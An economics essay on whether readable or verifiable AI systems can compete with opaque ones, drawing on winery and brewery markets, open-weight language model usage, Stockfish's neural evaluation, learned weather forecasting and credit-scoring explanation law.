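A verifiable system should reduce this problem, but only for customers who can check it. Most hospitals cannot read a formal proof, so they would have to trust somebody's label. A label is worth having when its requirements keep some producers out, as they do for "estate-bottled" wine. An American winery can use that term only if it owns or controls the vineyard, and the winery and vineyard must lie in the same officially recognised growing area. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, notes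 that mass producers rarely if ever make such wine because the requirements are so restrictive. An "explainable AI" label that a vendor can earn by attaching a post-hoc explanation would not keep anyone out.

### How small brewers and wineries survived

In 1985 the sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed an explanation for why small specialist firms often multiply just as a few giants take over an industry. In his theory, called resource partitioning, economies of scale lead large firms to compete for the centre of the market, where most customers are, and the losers close or sell up. The survivors are bigger but resemble one another, so together they serve a narrower range of tastes than the earlier, more varied firms did. Specialists can then survive by serving customers whose tastes the large firms no longer meet.

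*Organizational processes of resource partitioning* (Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, 2002) describes four ways specialists can keep buyers. They can occupy the edges of a market, customise their products, appeal to people who dislike mass production, or sell status.

Wine provides the most detailed test. The number of wineries in the United States fell from 989 in 1940 to 330 in 1967, and the four largest firms' share of capacity rose from 23% in 1940 to 52.4% in 1990. Economies of scale explain much of this consolidation, since a case of wine costs only 41% as much to produce at three million cases a year as at 5,000. Yet by 1990 the number of wineries had risen to 1,327, of which 1,140 were farm wineries, small producers of premium wine from named grapes.

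Swaminathan analysed the founding of 1,711 farm wineries between 1941 and 1990, and 416 failures among the 1,389 with complete records. More wineries opened and fewer closed when the industry was more concentrated. The measure of concentration excluded the effects of the mass producers' size, advertising and number of brands, and was meant to capture how similar the large firms had become.

The large firms could still hurt the small ones. Mass producers spent between about 12 and 56 cents a gallon on advertising, in 1987 dollars. By Swaminathan's estimates, an extra ten cents was associated with about a third fewer farm winery foundings and, less certainly, a failure rate about 17% higher. Swaminathan treats this advertising as one of Sutton's endogenous sunk costs because it let mass producers sell an image of quality that small wineries had relied on. When mass producers introduced more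 brands, fewer farm wineries were founded, but existing ones failed less often, contrary to Swaminathan's prediction about failures.

Staying small helped farm wineries survive, up to a point. Estimated failure rates were lowest at a capacity of roughly 23,000 gallons, well under the 100,000 that the trade regarded as the limit for a farm winery. Larger wineries lost their local character and had to compete with mass producers that had lower costs. Wineries with more vineyard land also failed less often, perhaps because they controlled the quality of their grapes and could use the estate label.

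A rival explanation, which Jacques Delacroix and Michael Solt proposed in the 1980s, is that Americans had developed a taste for fine wine, and this created a new niche regardless of what the large firms were doing. They used wine imports as a sign of that taste. In Swaminathan's data, higher imports went with fewer failures, as this explanation predicts, but also with fewer foundings, which it does not predict. States where people drank more wine did have more foundings. Concentration still had an effect after Swaminathan controlled for imports and wine consumption. But concentration is a single national figure for each year, so there are only about 50 observations of it, and many other things changed over the same period. New demand and concentration may both have contributed.

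Brewing followed a similar path. The number of American craft breweries rose from 413 in 2000 to 4,733 in 2019, in a market dominated by a few companies. In July 2008 the second- and third-largest American brewers combined their operations as MillerCoors, which provides a sharper test than the slow changes in wine. José Azar and Xabier Barriola used checkout records from 1,088 grocery stores in 36 states to see what happened to craft beer by 2011, and summarised the results for the Cato Institute.

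The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares, and is 1 for a monopoly. The merger raised it by 0.04 on average. An increase of that size was associated with 11.59% more craft brewers and a 1.35% rise in the price of commercial beer. But craft brewers' share of volume rose by only 0.04%, so few drinkers switched to them.

Azar and Barriola's explanation also differs from Carroll's. They suggest that higher prices for the big brands made people more willing to try other beers, which could have happened even if the large brewers kept serving the same tastes. The same could happen in AI if a few vendors of opaque systems gained enough power to raise prices, although cheap general-purpose systems would benefit as well as verifiable ones.

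#### When the segments stopped being separate

Large brewers such as Anheuser-Busch could brew craft-style beer, but at first they had trouble selling it because, as Swaminathan recounts from earlier work with Carroll, drinkers wanted beer from small firms using traditional methods. Wine was easier to imitate. By the early 1990s, large "value" producers were selling bottles at $7 to $10 that might otherwise have cost $12 to $16. Some farm wineries responded by behaving more like mass producers. One planned to spend $500,000 on promotion, up to 11% of its expected sales.

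Craft brewers later moved increasingly into the mainstream market, according to *Little Fish in a Big Pond* (Verhaal, Hoskins and Lundmark, 2017), which followed 289 of them over 11 years. Imitations by the large brewers helped them, apparently because ordinary drinkers got used to the taste. Breweries grew faster if they sold in their home market or offered a wider range of beers.

The movement in both directions weakens the assumption in Carroll's theory that firms change slowly. Organisational ecologists share this assumption, while economists mostly assume that firms adapt (Geroski, 2000, *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics*). The evidence from beer and wine suggests that firms can keep to their segments for a decade or two and then adapt.

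Imitation hurt specialist winemakers but helped craft brewers. Its effect on verifiable AI may depend on whether buyers can tell an imitation from the real product. Drinkers can compare an imitation craft beer with a real one. But a bank that receives a convincing, false explanation of a credit decision may never find out that it is false, so the imitation is less likely to lead the bank to want a verifiable system.

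### What users of language models do

Open-weight models are the best-documented case of a weaker AI product competing with a stronger one. They are opaque too, even though anyone can inspect their weights. But buyers can do things with them that closed models don't allow, such as modifying them and running them on their own computers.

Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a combined index. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude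 Fable 5.2. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about three months overall in October 2025, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. None of these figures suggests a gap that grows year after year.

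#### Market share

The main public source on usage is OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that passed through OpenRouter. Open-weight models grew to about a third of the total by late 2025, and the paper described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. But by mid-2026, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, open-weight models produced 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed.

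Open models' share of revenue is smaller than their share of tokens. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) warns that token counts understate the share of premium vendors, whose tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If that ratio applied to all closed models, open models' 69.1% of tokens would bring in only about 7–18% of revenue. The price gap is narrower for the newest models. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that the model costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and scores 55 on one index, compared with 58 for Opus. At half the price, 69.1% of tokens would bring in a little over half the revenue. OpenRouter's data also exclude people who use ChatGPT and similar products directly, so these shares describe developers who find it easy to switch models.

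Low prices explain much of this success. According to Interconnects, many people still pay for the most intelligent model, but open models save a lot of money once they can do a given task. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that their growth will come from repetitive automation. A company that sorts invoices gains nothing from a model that can also do research mathematics, so it places almost no value on extra quality. Verifiable systems could win such customers if they were cheap enough, but a verifiable system that costs more than its rival cannot compete on price as open models do.

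#### Switching and using several models

Developers adopt better models quickly. Fradkin studied three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025 and found that demand for each jumped and then settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not visibly from other companies' models. The other two releases, both Gemini models, caused no obvious fall in usage of any other model.

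Claude 3.7 Sonnet also kept more users than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it cost more ($3 per million tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without extended reasoning, compared with 72.9%). The comparison is not entirely fair, because Google limited use of the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, it suggests that developers cared about something the benchmark didn't measure, or that their tools worked better with Claude.

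Customers can keep using old models long after better ones arrive. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models still received 32% of requests in their sample from the last quarter of 2025, more than the newer V3.2. They suggest that a company that has tested a model and adjusted its software to it has good reason to keep it. Their data are a snapshot from one service, so they don't show how quickly customers eventually switch. Aubakirova and colleagues followed users over time and found that some early groups stayed far longer than later ones. The same inertia could help a verifiable system that has passed a hospital's tests, but it could also help an opaque system already installed there.

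Many people use more than one model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 82.4% of 170 active users surveyed used at least two AI assistants and 52.9% used three or more. Fradkin found the same in popular coding and chat applications. Some of these users are probably looking for something better, since Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude. But a customer who already pays for three systems can add a verifiable one without giving up the most capable one.

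### Paying for verifiability only where it matters

A company could use an opaque system for most of its work and a verifiable one only where a mistake would be very expensive. Banks and other firms already treat people this way when they let only a few employees make large payments. If the verifiable system costs ten times as much per task and handles 1% of tasks, the average cost of a task rises from 1 to

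0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09.

A company that uses the verifiable system for 1% of its tasks, at ten times the cost of the opaque one, pays a safety tax of 900% on those tasks but only 9% overall. In general, a system that costs m times as much on a fraction f of tasks adds f(m − 1) to the total, so one that costs 100 times as much on 0.1% of tasks adds 9.9%. In the first example, the supplier of the verifiable system receives about 9% of the company's spending for handling 1% of its tasks. Its system also largely complements the opaque one, so the supplier gains work when the company uses the opaque one more.

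But the company has to know which tasks are dangerous. If it can't pick out the critical 1% and has to send 10% of tasks to the expensive system to be sure of including them, the overall cost rises by 90%. Redesigning the work can help, for example by routing every change to a power station's controls through one narrow channel.

The tax can also grow over time. If the alternative becomes ten times cheaper and the verifiable system does not, the verifiable system will cost 100 times as much, and using it on 1% of tasks will nearly double the company's costs. This is Branwen's bottleneck, measured in money instead of time. To keep the tax at 9%, the verifiable system's costs have to fall as fast as the alternative's.

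Even a 9% tax gives a competitor a reason to skip the checks. A company that would bear the full cost of a disaster might willingly pay the tax, as it pays for insurance. But if most of the damage would fall on other people, the company will save money by skipping the checks unless customers, insurers or the law stop it.

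## Chess engines and weather forecasting

In both chess and weather forecasting, a readable method was already well established when a learned one arrived, and anyone could compare the two on public scores. Chess programmers deleted the readable method within three years, but weather forecasters still run theirs, partly because the learned models depend on its output.

### Stockfish's hand-written evaluation

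Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers maintain. It chooses a move by searching through possible sequences of moves and scoring the positions it reaches. From its first release in 2008 until 2020, the scores came from a formula that experts wrote by hand and tuned in test games.

*Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (2020) describes the formula as a linear combination of several factors, usually measured in hundredths of a pawn. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) lists 93 quantities that people could read out of Stockfish 8, including the value of the pieces, penalties for isolated or doubled pawns, and bonuses for knights on protected outposts. If the formula put White 80 points ahead, a player could see how much of that came from an extra pawn and how much from a safer king. The formula was the only readable part of the program, because nobody could follow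 the whole search by hand.

### The neural evaluation

On August 6, 2020, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE to Stockfish. Programmers had first used NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic inputs and learns from the evaluations of millions of positions. Only parts of it need recalculating after a typical move, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. It still roughly halves the number of positions the program can examine each second, but its more accurate evaluations make the program stronger overall.

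Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player who is d points ahead is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. In 60,000 fast games, the network beat the evaluation formula by 93 Elo points. It won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, scoring 63% of the available points. In a second test, with longer games and more processing power, the margin was 89 Elo points. Stockfish 12, released that September, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

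The gap then grew. Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, tested both evaluations in Stockfish 16, the 2023 release and the last to contain the formula. The network was rated 3779 and the formula 3484. With a lead of 295 rating points, the network should score about 85% of the points in games between them. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page in Stockfish's documentation, gives a gap of about 250 rating points.

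Another forum member objected that developers had by then adapted the search to the network, which may have put the formula at a disadvantage. This probably explains little of the gap, because an earlier version that relied on the formula was rated 3470 on the same list. Three years of improvements to the search had made almost no difference to the engine's rating with the formula.

### Removal

The developers kept the formula in the program for five releases without improving it. They hoped it might supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but according to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, this "did not materialize". By July 2023 the program used the formula only where a large difference in material had nearly decided the game, because its speed mattered more than its accuracy in those positions. The formula took up roughly a quarter of the code. Removing it lowered the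 program's rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each, and the developers decided it was no longer worth maintaining.

Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the readable formula. It used a second, smaller neural network for easily decided positions, the one task at which the formula had still been slightly better, and was up to 27 points stronger than Stockfish 16. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more and dropped the smaller network too.

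This is close to a pure case of competitive exclusion. The formula and the network did the same job for the same users, and both were free. Volunteers' time was scarce, and an hour spent on the network added more playing strength than an hour spent on the formula.

### Who kept the readable version

The chess website Lichess kept formula-based versions of Stockfish for web browsers that could not run the network. It did not plan to update them and expected them to fall further behind the network versions in strength. Users did not choose these versions for their readability. In a forum thread started by bufferunderrun, one person who had lost access to the newer engines got them back by updating the browser.

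A few people did want to read the evaluation. In the forum discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one participant wanted to switch individual terms on and off to imitate weaker players. They also compared the formula's evaluations with the network's to find instructive patterns, and said many grandmasters found this useful.

Researchers use the formula to study neural networks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used its terms to look for familiar chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied the same terms to another neural chess player, partly so that the chess community could understand its measurements. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) used ten of the terms to describe the positions where a computer stepped in to help a human player.

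In this work the formula complements the networks, but the researchers can keep using Stockfish 8, which dates from 2016, for free. Their demand therefore gives nobody a reason to develop the formula further.

### Physics-based and learned forecasts

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, starts from an estimate of its current state, and repeatedly applies the equations of motion to work out what happens next. People wrote the equations and can inspect them, although the model has to approximate processes smaller than a grid cell, such as thunderstorms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that these forecasts have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade.

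The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, runs one of the leading physics models, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). On February 25, 2025, it began running a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS. Developers train the AIFS on how past weather evolved, and it forecasts up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. An ensemble version, which followed on July 1, produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

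ECMWF (2025) reported that the first version outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and that the ensemble showed gains of the same size, including for surface temperature. The ensemble makes forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The energy comparison does not appear to include working out the starting conditions, which the learned model takes from the physics-based system.

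At launch, the learned ensemble used a 31 km grid, compared with 9 km for the physics model. ECMWF described the physics ensemble as "indispensable" for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system. But in May 2026, ECMWF (2026) introduced a second version of the learned model that forecasts waves and snow cover, and the variant that makes single forecasts did better than the newly upgraded physics model at both. The same upgrade gave the physics model more than 40 new ocean and sea-ice variables, so it still covers things that the learned model does not.

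### Extreme weather

Forecasts are usually most valuable when the weather is extreme, and the case for using physics models is stronger then. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published studies and found that the better method depends on what people want to know.

| Forecast | Learned models usually better | Physics models usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme temperatures | Tropics; summer heat; short to medium range | High latitudes; many places on land at longer range |
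| Strong winds | Typical errors in some regions | Peak winds in storms |
| Heavy rain | Location of the heaviest rain; high-resolution forecasts | Single forecasts of the most extreme amounts |
| Tropical cyclones | Track | Intensity |
| More than two weeks ahead | Longest ranges | Shorter ranges; cold waves and unusual events |

Record-breaking weather is harder for a learned model to predict because it may fall outside the model's training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The physics forecast was better for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger the further an event exceeded the previous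 record.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that this comparison was unfair. Developers typically train single-forecast learned models to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C and the record is 40°C. The learned model forecasts the average, 39°C, so it never predicts a record. A single run of a physics model forecasts either 36°C or 42°C, so it catches some records but also raises false alarms.

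Wessel and colleagues compared physics-based and learned ensembles on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the learned ensemble WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities for extreme heat.

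The choice of score can decide which model wins, even among single forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned models and ECMWF's physics model on the same records. The physics model tended to win on scores that counted only the occasions when a record occurred, and so left out false alarms. The learned models generally won on scores that included false alarms. One of those scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, so it may favour cautious forecasts. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the earlier study of records, co-wrote this paper. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's systematic errors before scoring it and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

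The physics models' apparent lead on record heat therefore seems to depend heavily on the scoring method. Their lead on storm intensity is more secure, because Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, and for only one year. Messori and colleagues also note that there are few independent tests of learned ensembles.

Different users may reasonably prefer different models. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the economic value of ECMWF's two systems for forecasting extreme temperature and wind. The physics model catches more extreme events, so it is worth more to people who can protect themselves cheaply, whereas the learned model raises fewer false alarms, so it is worth more where protection is expensive. These differences reduce the niche overlap between the models, although most users can look at both.

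### What learned models take from the physics model

Weather stations, satellites, ships and planes do not measure the whole atmosphere. Forecasters fill the gaps with data assimilation, which combines new observations (around 60 million at ECMWF) with a short forecast from the physics model. The result, called an analysis, is a complete estimate of the current weather. Both the physics model and the AIFS start their forecasts from this analysis.

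Applying the same method to old observations produces a reanalysis, a continuous record of past weather. Developers trained the AIFS ensemble on 38 years of ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis and eight years of its operational analyses, according to an ECMWF newsletter. ECMWF estimated in 2025 that the vast majority of learned systems depended on its reanalysis and analyses for both training and starting conditions.

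Changes to the physics model can therefore make a learned model's forecasts worse. After an upgrade changed the soil moisture estimates, the AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) nicknamed the problem "rain pox" and found that the model had learned a false connection between soil moisture and rainfall. Developers corrected the starting conditions and retrained the model to give soil moisture less weight.

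The May 2026 upgrade caused similar trouble. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, found that the new analysis made the existing AIFS perform worse, so they retrained it with five months of data from prototypes of the new physics system. The retrained model performed better than the old one would have, but its temperature errors in parts of the Arctic were still up to 30% larger than before the upgrade. The problem was smaller when they checked the forecasts against observations instead of the analysis. In its plans for the rest of the year, ECMWF (2026) considered it highly probable that each upgrade of the physics model would require an upgrade of the learned model.

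### Forecasting from observations alone

Several groups are trying to do without the physics model. *HealDA* (2026) replaces data assimilation with a neural network that turns a short period of observations into a complete starting state. It does not need a daily physics forecast, but its developers trained it to reproduce ERA5. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) goes from observations to a finished forecast and learns from both raw observations and reanalysis.

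ECMWF's experimental GraphDOP goes further by training only on observations, according to *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). It predicts what instruments will measure next, so it needs neither an analysis nor a reanalysis.

Weather models that learn from observations are not yet good enough to replace physics-based ones. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), which presents a regional system trained on local observations, reports that such models remain significantly behind operational physics models. As of October 2026, most learned models still started from an analysed state of the atmosphere, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

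### Why the physics model survived

In both chess and weather forecasting, the readable method faced a learned rival that did better on most public scores. Users could check the results without reading how either method worked, since a chess game ends in minutes and a forecast for tomorrow can be checked the next day, so readability was worth little to most of them.

The difference is that a chess network takes the positions of the pieces as input, which anyone can see, while a weather network needs the state of the whole atmosphere, which nobody can observe directly. The physics model estimates that state, and a better estimate should improve the learned forecasts too. The physics model therefore complements the learned one by supplying its input, even though the two compete as forecasters.

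Public money also helps keep the physics model running. ECMWF runs both systems and does not have to win customers for one at the other's expense. Its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) describes the objective as combining the strengths of the two approaches, not replacing physical modelling. A private company that had to pay for the physics model out of forecast sales might not share that objective.

Forecasters would no longer need the physics model to supply data if a learned system could produce equally good forecasts from observations alone. They probably depend on it most for starting conditions, because they need new ones several times a day. If ECMWF stopped running the physics model, the existing reanalysis would still be available for training, though it would gradually become out of date as the climate and the instruments changed. A learned system can also take over the supply of training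 data, as has happened in chess, where Stockfish's developers now rescore their training positions with a network from Leela, another neural chess program. A learned analysis could likewise supply training data for weather models if it proved more accurate than ECMWF's.

Physics models might still be useful for other tasks. In KIT's *Press Release 040/2026* (2026), on the study of records, the researchers suggested adding simulated extreme events to the training data. Physics models can also add detail to learned forecasts. Messori and colleagues describe how a regional physics model forecast the 2023 North China floods. With boundary conditions from Pangu-Weather, it gave useful warnings of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the boundary conditions came from an American physics model. But people would keep using physics models for these tasks only while they did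 them better than learned models, however readable the physics models were.

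## Credit scoring and the duty to explain

American and European law entitles people to an explanation when a lender turns them down, so lenders need to know something about how their models work. Lenders have also used readable models for decades, which makes credit a good test of whether a legal duty can keep such models in use.

### Points-based scores

A scorecard awards a fixed number of points for each fact about a person and adds them up. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced one for consumers in March 2026. It uses twelve criteria to produce a score from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA shows the same score to the consumer and the lender. The table applies three of the criteria to two imaginary people. It uses SCHUFA's points for payment defaults and the points given in SCHUFA's *Age of the oldest bank contract* and *Age of the oldest credit card*.

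| Criterion | Anna | Points | Ben | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | None | 264 | One, settled two years ago | 152 |
| Oldest bank contract | Ten years | 49 | Ten years | 49 |
| Oldest credit card | Five years | 59 | No card | 24 |
| Total for these criteria | | 372 | | 225 |

Ben is 147 points behind, 112 because of the default and 35 because of the card. He can also see that his first credit card would earn no points for six months and 23 after a year, one fewer than he gets for having no card. If he thinks that is unfair, he can identify the scoring rule he objects to.

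The points usually come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the chance *p* that someone will repay:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

The x's are facts about the person, and the b's are weights estimated from past borrowers. A scorecard rescales the weights into whole numbers, often so that every 20 additional points double the odds of repayment. If 30 people with 600 points repay for each one who defaults, then 60 people with 620 points repay for each one who defaults, and the chance of default falls from 3.2% to 1.6%.

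A score built with logistic regression can still be hard to read. SCHUFA's old scores also used this method, and Blasek (2025) counts more than 250 criteria across six industry scores. According to heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, applying for a credit card at a new bank affected six factors, which interacted with one another. SCHUFA could only tell people that the effect depended on the individual case.

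A boosted-tree model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. One tree might check whether someone has applied for three loans this month and, if so, whether their oldest account is less than a year old. Because trees can combine criteria this way, a new card can be harmless for one person and a bad sign for another, so it has no fixed point value. But if developers limit each tree to a single criterion, the result is again a sum that people can read line by line. A neural network mixes all the inputs through several layers of weighted sums and is usually even harder to follow.

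### American law

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Writing only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each criterion with the average for applicants who barely passed and reporting the largest shortfalls, which is easy with a scorecard. But the commentary allows other methods, and lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone.

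In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A second circular, published in the Federal Register (2024), added that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if it was not the real one.

The bureau's list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the first circular was withdrawn on May 12, 2025. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, by the law firm WBK, lists several withdrawn items on AI and rejection notices. The duty to explain remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A revision of Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not concern rejection notices. One of them removes the "effects test",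 under which a lending practice could be illegal if it disadvantaged a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to look for such effects in their models.

Bank supervisors have also relaxed their guidance. On April 17, 2026, three agencies replaced the model-risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still counts complexity as a source of risk and calls for more rigorous testing of riskier models. But the guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on unsafe practices or violations of the law.

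The new guidance also allows banks to use "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models when examining a model's theoretical construction is impractical. This suits opaque models with explanations attached. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). It and the other agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

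### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in December 2023. According to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders give it a determining role. The GDPR prohibits such decisions unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents or national law authorises them.

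The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the company had used and how. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

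This ruling helps opaque models almost as much as it restricts them. A company can rerun any model with different data to see how the result would have changed, without examining the model's internal reasoning. It can then truthfully tell a customer that paying off one loan would have changed the decision. But usually many different changes would have done so, and the company chooses which ones to mention.

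Germany has gone further with Section 37a of its data protection act, which took effect on November 20, 2026, under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). People can ask which data and criteria went into their score, the relative weight of the most influential criteria, and what the score means. They can also challenge a decision based on the score and have a human decide instead.

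The section does not require a particular type of model. Anyone can compare the weights in a scorecard, but the operator of a boosted-tree model would have to calculate an equivalent, such as each criterion's average influence. Courts have not yet settled whether an average would satisfy the new law.

Section 37a also bans the use of some data, including age, sex, social media data, addresses and payments into and out of bank accounts. Flexible models usually gain the most from large amounts of varied data, so the ban probably narrows their performance advantage over scorecards. It could affect scorecards too, since SCHUFA's twelve criteria, listed in BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, include how long someone has lived at their current address. Bitkom (2026), a German technology industry association, objected to the ban on address data.

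The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. A draft circulated among member states in early 2026 appears to drop that change, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for credit scoring.

### The gap in accuracy

In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a contest using data on about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes. It asked teams to build an opaque model that predicted who would fall seriously behind on payments, and then to explain it. Rudin's team at Duke University built a readable model instead. The model grouped 23 inputs into ten small scores, covering areas such as late payments and recent applications, and combined those into a final risk. The team found that the best opaque models and the best readable ones differed in accuracy by less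 than one percentage point. FICO gave the team a special award, but the main prize went to another entry.

The contest data were unusually favourable to simple models. FICO had turned the raw credit reports into meaningful summaries, and one of the 23 inputs was a risk estimate from outside the dataset. The result shows that a readable model can match an opaque one once somebody has prepared good inputs, but it is weaker evidence that one can do so with raw payment records.

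Later comparisons had mixed results. In 2015, Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that combinations of many models generally beat logistic regression. In 2021, Björn Gunnarsson and colleagues found that boosted trees did better than deep neural networks at credit scoring, so the most opaque method was not the most accurate. Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common alternatives in 2025, using 20 datasets of various kinds, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

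Neural networks have since improved on data in tables. In tests published in 2025, TabPFN, a network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets, beat carefully tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Lenders with millions of past customers have far larger tables. But if such networks keep improving, the gap could start to grow, though chance events such as illness and job loss limit how well any model can predict repayment.

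More complex credit models can bring lenders sizeable gains. In 2021, Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó of the Bank of Spain used records from a major Spanish bank to compare boosted trees with a simple form of logistic regression. They estimated that the trees could reduce the bank's regulatory capital requirement by 12.4–17%, but they also found that more complex methods did not always predict better.

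SCHUFA deliberately gave up some accuracy to make its score easier to explain. It told heise online that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better than its 2016 predecessor, but that removing criteria that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, cancelled that gain. SCHUFA therefore expected the readable score to be about as accurate as the old one. The loss should be measured against the opaque score SCHUFA could have built from the same new data, but it has not said how much more accurate that score would have been.

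### What a small gain is worth

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $6,000 on each default. If a better model reduces the default rate from 4.0% to 3.8%, it prevents 200 defaults and saves $1.2 million a year. A credit union that makes 2,000 such loans a year would save only $24,000, which would not pay for an analyst to build the model and defend it to regulators. Small lenders may therefore keep their scorecards longer than large ones, unless a vendor spreads the cost of an opaque model across many of them.

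Competition can make a small gain in accuracy worth more. Suppose a scorecard can't distinguish two equally large groups of borrowers, one with a 2% default rate and the other with 6%. The lender charges everyone $240 to cover the average expected loss. A rival with a better model recognises the safer group and charges them $120, so they leave. The first lender still charges $240, but its remaining borrowers cost it an average of $360 each, so it loses an average of $120 per loan.

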